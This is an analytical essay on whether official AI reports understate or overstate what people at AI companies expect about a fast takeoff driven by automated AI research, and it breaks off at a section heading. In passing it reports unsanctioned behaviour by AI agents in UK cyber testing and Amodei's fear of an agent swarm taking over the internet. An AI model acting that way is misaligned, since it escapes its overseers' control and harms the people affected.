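# Do official AI assessments understate or overstate what AI insiders expect about takeoff?

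## Takeoff, AI insiders and official assessments

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the shorter that period, the faster the takeoff. Computer scientists have speculated about such a period since the 1950s. It has become a practical matter because the companies that build the most capable AI models now aim to have AI do their research. Governments and international bodies publish reports on where AI is heading, and critics disagree about whether these reports make too little or too much of a rapid takeoff.

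A fast takeoff lasts months or less, or packs many years of earlier progress into one or two. Other writers define it differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" for minutes, hours or days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online guide to these usages, also lists "no takeoff", the view that growth will never reach such rates. Some writers also use "slow" to mean smooth. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticises this usage because smooth change may well take less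 calendar time than abrupt change. For the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson proposed something easier to measure: the time between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can automate all of them.

### How automated research could speed up a takeoff

Automation of AI research means AI systems doing the work of the researchers and engineers who build them. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simple account of why this might matter. A coding assistant does perhaps 1% of the work of making its successor, a later system might do 50%, and a system that can do anything people do would by definition do 100%. AI works faster than people, and a company can run many copies of it, so progress speeds up as AI's share of the work rises. If each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last did, the result is runaway growth in ability,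 called an intelligence explosion. Most of the current argument about fast takeoff concerns this route.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and a model uses about 500,000 of them to do a day of research work. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty in either direction, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

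Whether so large a workforce would keep accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, the quality of AI software, A, grows with research labour, E, according to

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how steeply new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or, put differently, if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would run ten times as fast as today after some 17 months, and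 a year's worth of present-day progress would take about five weeks.

That calculation shows that a fast takeoff is possible under the stated assumptions, but not how likely it is. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r extends below 1, where progress fades instead of accelerating. The estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so they may count gains that hardware made possible as software progress. However, most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including these would raise r. The equation leaves out other frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss: experiments need computing power and data, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more regardless of how capable its designers are.

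### Arriving soon and taking off fast

*Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, makes the usual distinction between timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives, and takeoff speed, which concerns what follows. A person can expect human-level AI within two years and gradual change after it, or expect it only in 2050, with all the change then happening in a few months.

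In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra compares three views of what would follow if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On a fast-takeoff view, AI improves itself through software alone, becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a slow-takeoff view, the feedback loop also depends on factories and chip production, so the transformation takes years. Sceptics think that research would go modestly faster, or that automation would merely keep it from stagnating. The three camps would give a government very different advice, even though they accept the same start date.

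The two questions are somewhat related. Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect a later start. However, those who predict "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the common name for roughly human-level AI) within a year or two often have a less capable system in mind than others do, and measuring takeoff from a less capable system makes it look longer. A forecast of early AGI, whether from a chief executive or a government panel, is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster expects a fast takeoff.

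Nobody can observe a takeoff yet, so much of the debate relies on an indirect measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the AI's chance of success on that curve is 50%.

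Time horizons are easy to misread. A system with a two-hour horizon usually works alone for much less than two hours, and it does not have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly well-specified software problems that a newcomer could attempt without knowing the project, so they are cleaner than most paid work. One of the measure's main creators complained in a note from METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

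Time horizons initially doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled about every three months. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the recent trend that AI will handle projects of several months by mid-2028. By May 2026, however, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the trend is hardest to measure at the long horizons that matter most.

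### Who the insiders are

An insider is a person who works, or recently worked, at a company building the most capable models. Insiders include leaders, research staff and former staff, and their views should not be treated as one group's. Company leaders know plans and unreleased results that few others see, but whenever they speak in public they are also addressing investors, customers and legislators. Research staff know firsthand how much of their own work AI does, though perhaps only within one team. Former staff can speak more freely, but their knowledge soon goes out of date, and those who resigned over safety may hold stronger views than the colleagues who stayed.

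Academic surveys have begun to make these distinctions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025: seven current and four former research scientists from the leading companies, nine academics, and five people from other firms and nonprofits. Because the sample was not random and included only eleven insiders, the study is better evidence of how people reason than of how common each view is.

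The line between insiders and the authors of official reports is less tidy than the labels suggest. The paper by Chan and colleagues has among its co-authors Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and also the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads two of the main international assessments. It remains a paper by individuals. An official assessment is a report on AI that a government or an intergovernmental body writes, commissions or mandates, and such reports come in four types:

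- International scientific reports review published evidence for many governments at once. Bengio (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led over 100 experts under a mandate from the nations at the 2023 Bletchley summit, while the forty members behind the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) answer to a General Assembly resolution.
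- Government AI institutes test models and publish what they find. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, issued an incident report in August 2026 on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during its cyber testing.
- Intelligence assessments treat AI as one threat among many: ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, gave it a few paragraphs in its annual testimony to the Senate, mostly on cyber operations, foreign rivals and keeping humans in control.
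- Commissioned studies are the work of outside contractors. For a report to the US State Department, the firm Gladstone AI spoke, according to VentureBeat, with more than 200 government employees, experts and workers at AI companies.

### Two accusations

People who think official assessments give fast takeoff too little weight can argue that AI companies see the automation of research before anyone else, because they use new systems internally first and never share much of the relevant data. A panel that relies on published studies therefore describes the field as it was some months ago. These critics can add that drafting by consensus removes whatever the most cautious authors or governments will not accept. For most technologies the next edition would correct this, but if years of progress can fit into months, it may come too late. Chan and colleagues warn that the chance to act may be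 lost once an intelligence explosion begins. Some of the people responsible for the reports concede part of this argument. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave the pace of the field as their reason for publishing an update between editions.

The opposite accusation is capture, meaning that a public body's judgements are shaped to serve the interests or beliefs of an outside group. Critics who make it point out that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion and that the case for one consists of trends and models. They say the idea reaches governments through the safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Companies have reason to welcome the idea, they argue, because a product thought to be close to superhuman ability attracts money and draws regulators'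 attention away from present harms. An official report then lends a government's authority to a belief that began in a small group with a stake in it.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the funding of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) accused AI companies of flooding the debate with future risks. Neither charge, as stated, concerns the people who wrote the scientific reports, so a claim that lobbying shaped the text of an assessment needs separate evidence. Such influence does not follow automatically. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, regretted a "drastic shift" in the wider debate towards speculation in Princeton University's *Princeton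 SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, but described the report itself as an important evidence-based overview.

Both accusations can be partly right. Late information might push a report toward understating what insiders expect, while the choice of advisers pushes it toward overstating it. A moderate conclusion would be consistent with either influence, both or neither.

### Gap, error and attention

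A gap is the difference between a report's position and the insiders' position, while an error is the difference between the report's position and what happens. Critics on both sides confuse the two, usually by assuming that the group they trust is correct.

Suppose, as an illustration, that insiders give a fast takeoff a probability of 50%, academics give it 5%, and an official report gives it 20%. The last two columns of the table show the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

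| Invented case | Probability of fast takeoff | Compared with the report | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 50% | 30 points higher | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Official report | 20% | – | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Academics | 5% | 15 points lower | 0.90 | 0.0025 |

The report's 20% estimate understates what the insiders expect and overstates what the academics expect. It is closer to the academics' estimate in percentage points but slightly closer to the insiders' in odds, since the insiders' odds are 4 times the report's and the report's are 4.75 times the academics'. These comparisons don't show whether 20% is right. The insiders' estimate will have been the most accurate if a fast takeoff happens, and the academics' if it doesn't. But a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability, because an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five.

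How much space a report should give a scenario depends on the stakes as well as the probability, so a long chapter on takeoff may not reflect great confidence that it will happen. Suppose preparing for a fast takeoff costs $1 million and would avert a loss of $100 million if one came. Preparation is then worthwhile at any probability above 1%. The probabilities given by the insiders, the academics and the report would all justify it, even though the highest is ten times the lowest. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that the stakes justify serious attention although much remains uncertain. But time spent on one danger is not available for others. Brookings accepts that policymakers must eventually face the risk, but would have them devote most of their effort to more urgent ones.

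Real comparisons are harder than the invented one because official reports often give no probabilities. The 2026 Safety Report, in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, treats a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration before 2030 as all plausible. Insiders' probabilities and official ones may also refer to different events. Suppose the 50% in the example is the insiders' probability of a fast takeoff once human-level AI exists, and they give a 60% chance that such AI exists by 2030. They would then give a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2030 and a fast takeoff follows. If the report's 20% refers to that combined event, the gap is 10 points instead of 30.

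A critic who uses "underweight" therefore needs to say what they are comparing the report with. They may mean that it falls short of what company staff expect, what the evidence supported at publication, what later happened, or the attention the stakes deserve. In the invented case, the complaint is true measured against the insiders' expectations, false against the academics', and undecided against later events.

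## What people inside AI companies say about takeoff

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies released a short public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories thought it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but saw "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The letter contains no date, no probability and no estimate of how long a takeoff would last, so it could be signed both by people who expect an intelligence explosion within two years and by people who think one unlikely but worth preparing for.

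The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. Some news coverage presented this as a stronger demand. ABC7 San Francisco ran a CNN report under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) was closer to the text, describing tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* was also closer, and noted that the employees had not called for a stop or a pause.

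The number of signatories kept rising after the letter's release. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 on the first day. The letter's page showed 1,171 a day later, and the software developer and blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August.

The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on release day and counted signatories by employer in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), finding 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly half came from Anthropic, which, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), has built its brand on being the responsible AI company. Of the 1,134 people on the list that day, 267 withheld their names. The list includes recruiters and sales staff as well as research scientists, so not everyone counted builds models. It is also little guide to the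 views of those who didn't sign. Google and Meta each employ tens of thousands of people, most of whom do not work on advanced AI, and an employee might stay off the list out of disagreement, caution or lack of interest.

Several of the most senior people in the industry did sign. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and co-founder Jack Clark; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, are not among the first twenty names shown on the page.

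### What company leaders expect

Clark (2026) gives the most precise forecast. In *Import AI 455*, the 4 May issue of his newsletter, he put the chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at about 60%. He gave 30% for 2027. These figures imply a chance of about 43% that it happens in 2028 if it has not happened by the end of 2027. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought someone might demonstrate it with a smaller and cheaper model within a year or two.

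He based the forecast mainly on public evidence. In one test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make that code run four times as fast. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 made it run 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. In a harder test, PostTrainBench, AI agents take small models and train them further to do well on a set of benchmarks. The best agents scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for the versions human teams produced.

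Clark argues from these results that AI research is mostly engineering. Researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again, and they seldom need a radical new idea. AI could therefore automate most of the work even if it remained uncreative, although progress would then be slower. His main doubt is whether AI can produce the new ideas that research sometimes needs. Ten years after the program AlphaGo surprised Go experts with its "move 37", no AI system has produced a more impressive flash of insight, and he counts this as mild evidence against his view. He says that if no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people must repair.

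This is a forecast of when full automation arrives, not of how quickly AI would improve afterwards. A model might train a successor that is only slightly better, or need many months to do it. Clark has been less exact about speed. He told Axios in May that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further", and described an intelligence explosion as AI systems suddenly improving at blinding speed, without saying how many months he had in mind. He had already written in *Import AI 406*, in March 2025, that AI would probably automate AI research and that this would lead to a "software explosion" (Clark, 2025).

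Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark published with his colleague Marina Favaro on 4 June 2026, describes three possible futures without giving any of them a probability. In the first, which they considered unlikely, progress stalls for lack of research judgement or computing power. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose the research directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, at a pace set by the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods. Favaro and Clark thought that Anthropic was probably heading into the second. That seems to conflict with Clark's 60% probability of full automation by the end of 2028, but the two are compatible if a period of human direction comes first and ends within about two years.

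Whether people keep a role makes a large difference to speed. Favaro and Clark refer to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of research work ten times as fast as people do, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research could go at most five times as fast, because people would still need as long as before for the remaining fifth. This limit disappears only when AI does all of the work. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic already has this problem, since Claude now writes code faster than employees can review it.

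In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. To test research judgement, Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to propose the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's proposal better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time. Researchers evidently still contributed a good deal to choosing what to do next.

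In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster", mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. He called this "recursive self-improvement" and said that it was starting to happen across the industry. In June, Favaro and Clark used the same term for an AI system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and wrote that Anthropic was not there yet. The change from "not yet" to "starting" may reflect three months of rapid progress, but at least part of it comes from Amodei's looser definition.

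Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, if it behaved as badly as one involved in a recent security incident at OpenAI but was more capable. He also thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. But in the same essay he gave AI 5 to 10 years to cure most major diseases, which suggests that he does not expect every effect of advanced AI to arrive within months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause but proposed speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, so he evidently regarded the full version as still to come. He did not put a probability on a fast takeoff in either essay's account of the acceleration.

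In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) recalled that research in 2023 had convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". According to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！*, a Chinese article that translates parts of the essay, he now strongly expects, based on internal results that outsiders cannot see, that progress can continue at its present pace until AI improves itself recursively. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a piece also titled *An Alien Mind*, summarised this as an expectation of recursive self-improvement within a few years.

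In the same week, OpenAI said that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers work, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). That figure is hard to convert into a rate of progress, because three extra days of routine experiments may advance the field less than one day spent choosing the right experiment.

Hassabis's view of takeoff is harder to determine. Stephanie Chan, a Google research scientist who signed the letter, named him among the leaders who publicly support being able to slow down. This suggests he takes rapid acceleration seriously, but it does not show how fast he expects takeoff to be. Clark considered Google DeepMind the most cautious of the three leading companies about automating research.

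### The 2025 interviews

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and promised them anonymity, whereas letters and essays show what people chose to make public. The interviewers asked participants whether they expected an intelligence explosion that would eventually continue without human intervention, what might prevent it, and how worried they were.

Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen worried that it would amplify all the other risks, for example by speeding up the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and 17 worried that regulators and other institutions would adapt too slowly.

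Of the 25 participants, 20 ranked automated research among the gravest risks and 16 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 did both. Worry about automated research is therefore a poor measure of how many people expect a fast takeoff, and so are the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*. However, only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

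Participants agreed more about the early stages than the later ones. Seventeen described AI first becoming very good at programming, then taking over parts of research, and eventually running whole projects. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be the harder part. Two of them thought that AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student said this might be difficult because most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience often cannot pick out the important ones in advance.

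Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some participants saw computing power as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth. A researcher at one of the leading companies argued that once models can reliably judge their own answers, the need for human time will "drop out" as a constraint on progress.

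Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics were more divided, and several thought the field would need conceptual breakthroughs first. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible. The four former company researchers held mixed views.

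### Why company and academic researchers disagree

Company researchers attributed their confidence partly to experience. One participant said people inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and also remember the arguments for why progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". If this is the main cause of the divide, academics should come to agree as they see the same evidence. But AI's improvement under human direction is only indirect evidence about what will happen once AI directs the research.

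Participants also described strong social pressures in universities. A professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. The field's history of unfulfilled promises adds to the scepticism. Another academic said that anyone who brings up the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher suggested that university staff fear losing funding if they discuss it. Academics' doubts about an intelligence explosion may therefore partly reflect what they feel safe saying.

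Company staff face pressure in the other direction. Those interviewed said that colleagues regularly discuss self-improving AI and that managers encourage these discussions. Some participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for these companies. If so, part of the divide would exist regardless of what staff learn about takeoff on the job, because people who already expect rapid progress would be more likely to join. The more sceptical participants also said that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

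Both explanations could be true, and the interviews cannot show how much each contributes. To separate experience from selection, researchers would need to ask people for forecasts before they joined a company and again afterwards. Interviews with former staff are a weak substitute. Their mixed views fit the idea that leaving, or the reasons for leaving, makes people less certain of rapid progress, but four people are too few to establish this.

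Views on takeoff may also differ by country. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there generally regard an intelligence explosion as impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies focus on applications. Participants familiar with Germany and the United Kingdom reported similar scepticism there. Field and colleagues treat these comparisons as speculative because so few of their participants came from outside the United States.

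Academics continued to object in 2026. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of progress that "maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't", and argued that more AI-written code shows only that the technology is helpful. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the large companies of joining a "hype train". Giansiracusa's point about code identifies a gap in the evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that its own figure of eight times as much code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and a gain in productivity need not speed up model improvement by the same amount.

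The way Field and colleagues recruited participants limits what anyone can conclude from the numbers. They found seven through published papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, several of them on closely related topics, and ten through recommendations and contacts made in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and also funded the study. All three routes favour people who already think about automated research, and only about one in seven of those invited agreed to take part. Field and colleagues deliberately looked for dissenters, which widens the range of arguments but does not make the proportions representative.

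The counting also has problems. One person devised the categories and applied them alone, so nobody can check whether a second reader would have agreed. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude classify the transcripts for the charts comparing groups, including the one on how clear the path to automation is. The published figures also don't entirely match. In the study's summary, 17 of 25 participants expect companies to increasingly keep advanced research systems for internal use, but in the detailed results, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expect this. The two counts may come from different questions, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on any single number.

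### Whether leaders are typical of their staff

Signatories' comments on *Pacing the Frontier* give a more recent view of staff opinion, though only 70 of the first 1,134 left one. All wrote in a personal capacity. The examples below, from akrolsmir's copy, show how much their expectations varied.

| Signatory | Employer | View of speed or timing |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | The world is racing towards an intelligence explosion, comparable to a runaway nuclear chain reaction |
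| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The present pace is not yet dangerous, but automated research could make it so over the next couple of years |
| Michael Tontchev | Meta | Superhuman AI will probably arrive in 3 to 10 years |
| Joshua Achiam | OpenAI | Unsure whether automated research is the right thing for government to pace, though other capabilities may justify it |

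Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the leading companies are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. The range from Tontchev, who is also at Meta, would allow that to take until 2036. Both were writing about when such AI arrives, not about takeoff speed.

Some staff are more alarmed than their leaders. Jacob Coxon, who signed the letter while working at Anthropic, announced in September that he was leaving the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes him as saying "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Amodei, by contrast, thinks companies can build AI safely if they slow down enough. Coxon's departure suggests that he holds his view strongly, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues share it.

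Others expect a less dramatic takeoff. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that people wrongly imagine self-improvement as something that doesn't exist today and somebody will one day switch on. To this researcher, it seemed "much more gradual". The researcher was also impressed by how openly company leaders discussed the danger, so a gradual view does not necessarily come from ignoring it. Another company researcher thought AI might reach a supposedly critical threshold, such as automating research, and it might turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

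Mowshowitz drew a stronger conclusion from the letter, writing in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. The first claim is reasonable, given the text they signed. Terror fits some of the comments, such as Gao's, but not Hadfield's or Achiam's, and more than nine in ten signatories left no comment.

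At least a substantial group of staff therefore seem to share their leaders' view that automated research is close and potentially dangerous. Participants in the 2025 interviews generally said that their colleagues and organisations saw the risk much as they did, which supports this, although people are often poor judges of what their colleagues think. It remains unknown whether staff also share leaders' expectations about how soon full automation will arrive or how fast a takeoff would be. Finding out would require a random sample of staff, each giving probabilities for the same defined events. Clark's 60% is one co-founder's forecast about the arrival of automated research, so it would be a mistake to judge an official report against it as though it were insiders' probability of a fast takeoff.

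## What official reports say about takeoff, set beside the insiders

This comparison of official assessments with insiders' expectations covers four things in each text: any probability its authors give, the period they mean, whether acceleration appears in the summary or only in the body, and the words they use to hedge. Four official assessments from late 2025 to mid-2026 contain enough about AI's future to compare.

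The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents results from two years of the institute's own tests on models released up to October 2025. Section 1.3 of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, covers what AI may be able to do by 2030. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) released its Annual Threat Assessment in March. *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, by the journalist Klippenstein (2026), later collected the assessment's warnings about AI. The United Nations released the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 1 July.

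The comparison also includes a 2026 strategy paper on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from RAND, a think tank with Pentagon funding. The paper advises the US government but is not an official assessment. Clark (2026) summarised it in *Import AI 473* on 21 September.

The last column of the table pairs each document with a statement by insiders from the same month, or as close to it as possible.

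| Document | Probability of faster progress | Period | Where acceleration appears | Typical hedge | Insiders at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, models to October 2025 | None | "The coming years" | Automated AI research appears in a chart note and a list of tests | "Plausible", "may" | August–September 2025: most company researchers interviewed see a clear path to automated research |
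| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | None of their own; they cite 20% and 8% from a pilot study | To 2030 | Summary (as an example in brackets) and body | "Could", "little expert consensus" | 4 May 2026: Clark gives 60% for a model training its own successor by the end of 2028 |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | None | Mainly the next year | No mention of superintelligence, according to Klippenstein | "Expected to have a significant impact" | March 2026: Anthropic's research staff estimate that AI makes them about four times as productive |
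| United Nations panel, July 2026 | None | Undated short, medium and long term | Faster progress in the summary; the research feedback loop only in the body | "Potentially", "some forecasters expect" | 28 July 2026: over a thousand employees write that companies "could be close to automating AI research" |
| RAND (think tank), as summarised by Clark, September 2026 | None | No dates | Superintelligence is in the title | "Uncertain path" | September 2026: Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer |

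The probability column is almost empty for insiders as well as for official reports. Among the insiders in the table, only Clark gives probabilities, and both are for the arrival of automated research (30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028). The only probabilities of faster progress come from the pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite.

### Four scenarios for 2030

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, worked with the Safety Report's team on four scenarios for 2030. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible.

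| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What leads there | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does a range of tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Current methods reach fundamental limits, or investment falls sharply | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant with good memory and standard reasoning, but little ability to learn new skills | Larger models still help, but returns shrink and hardware, energy and data run short | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
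| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks under high-level direction | Bigger training runs, better reasoning systems and new algorithms, with no hard limits before 2030 | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | The equivalent of a human remote worker, at or above human level in cognitive tasks | Major algorithmic breakthroughs, plus growing contributions from AI coding assistants | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

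Only the acceleration scenario has AI speeding up its own development, and it ends roughly where a takeoff would begin. By 2030, its AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work but mostly still lag behind in physical work. As the Safety Report presents it, the scenario does not cover how quickly these systems would improve afterwards. The scenarios therefore address when human-level AI might arrive, but not how fast a takeoff would be.

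Clark's forecast for automated research describes a similar level of ability. An AI system that matches people at all cognitive work should be able to do AI research, including training a successor. But Clark thinks AI will more likely than not reach this level by the end of 2028, while the Safety Report presents it as one of four possibilities for 2030, without saying which is most likely.

Because Bengio and colleagues give no probabilities for their four scenarios, it is hard to say whether the text understates or overstates anything. A reader may assume that each scenario has about a 25% chance. Bengio and colleagues do not suggest this, and it would give acceleration more weight than the pilot study's forecasters gave to a threefold speed-up. A reader could equally take the acceleration scenario as an outlier included for completeness, and the text fits both readings.

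Bengio and colleagues come closest to describing a fast takeoff in a short passage on automated research. They write that if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next one easier, "decades of progress could happen in years". This would count as a fast takeoff if it took only one or two years. The passage appears under the heading "What bottlenecks might slow down progress?" and a subheading stating that the size of any acceleration is unclear. The executive summary mentions AI that speeds up AI research only in brackets, as an example of what might cause dramatic acceleration.

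The hedge about "little expert consensus" is fair as a description of experts in general. Even *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts in detail how automating AI research would affect progress, says there is "nothing close to an expert consensus" on when human-level AI will arrive. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047, though their answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. However, "expert" covers both company researchers and academics, and combining the two groups leaves out the fact that the people closest to the work disagreed less in Field and colleagues' interviews.

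### Changes from the January 2025 edition

Bengio and colleagues made two changes in the second (2026) edition that affect how it treats takeoff. They added scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, to give policymakers more specific futures to consider. They also narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the first edition's coverage of bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. This leaves more room to discuss acceleration.

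The overall judgement changed less than the presentation. The first edition had already outlined trajectories of rapid progress, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that events since then had largely been consistent with those trajectories. They also noted that AI developers now routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate synthetic data. This is evidence that AI had begun to help with its own development, but they do not estimate how much such automation speeds up AI progress, and they list this effect among the main gaps in the evidence.

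### Where the 20%, 8% and 18% come from

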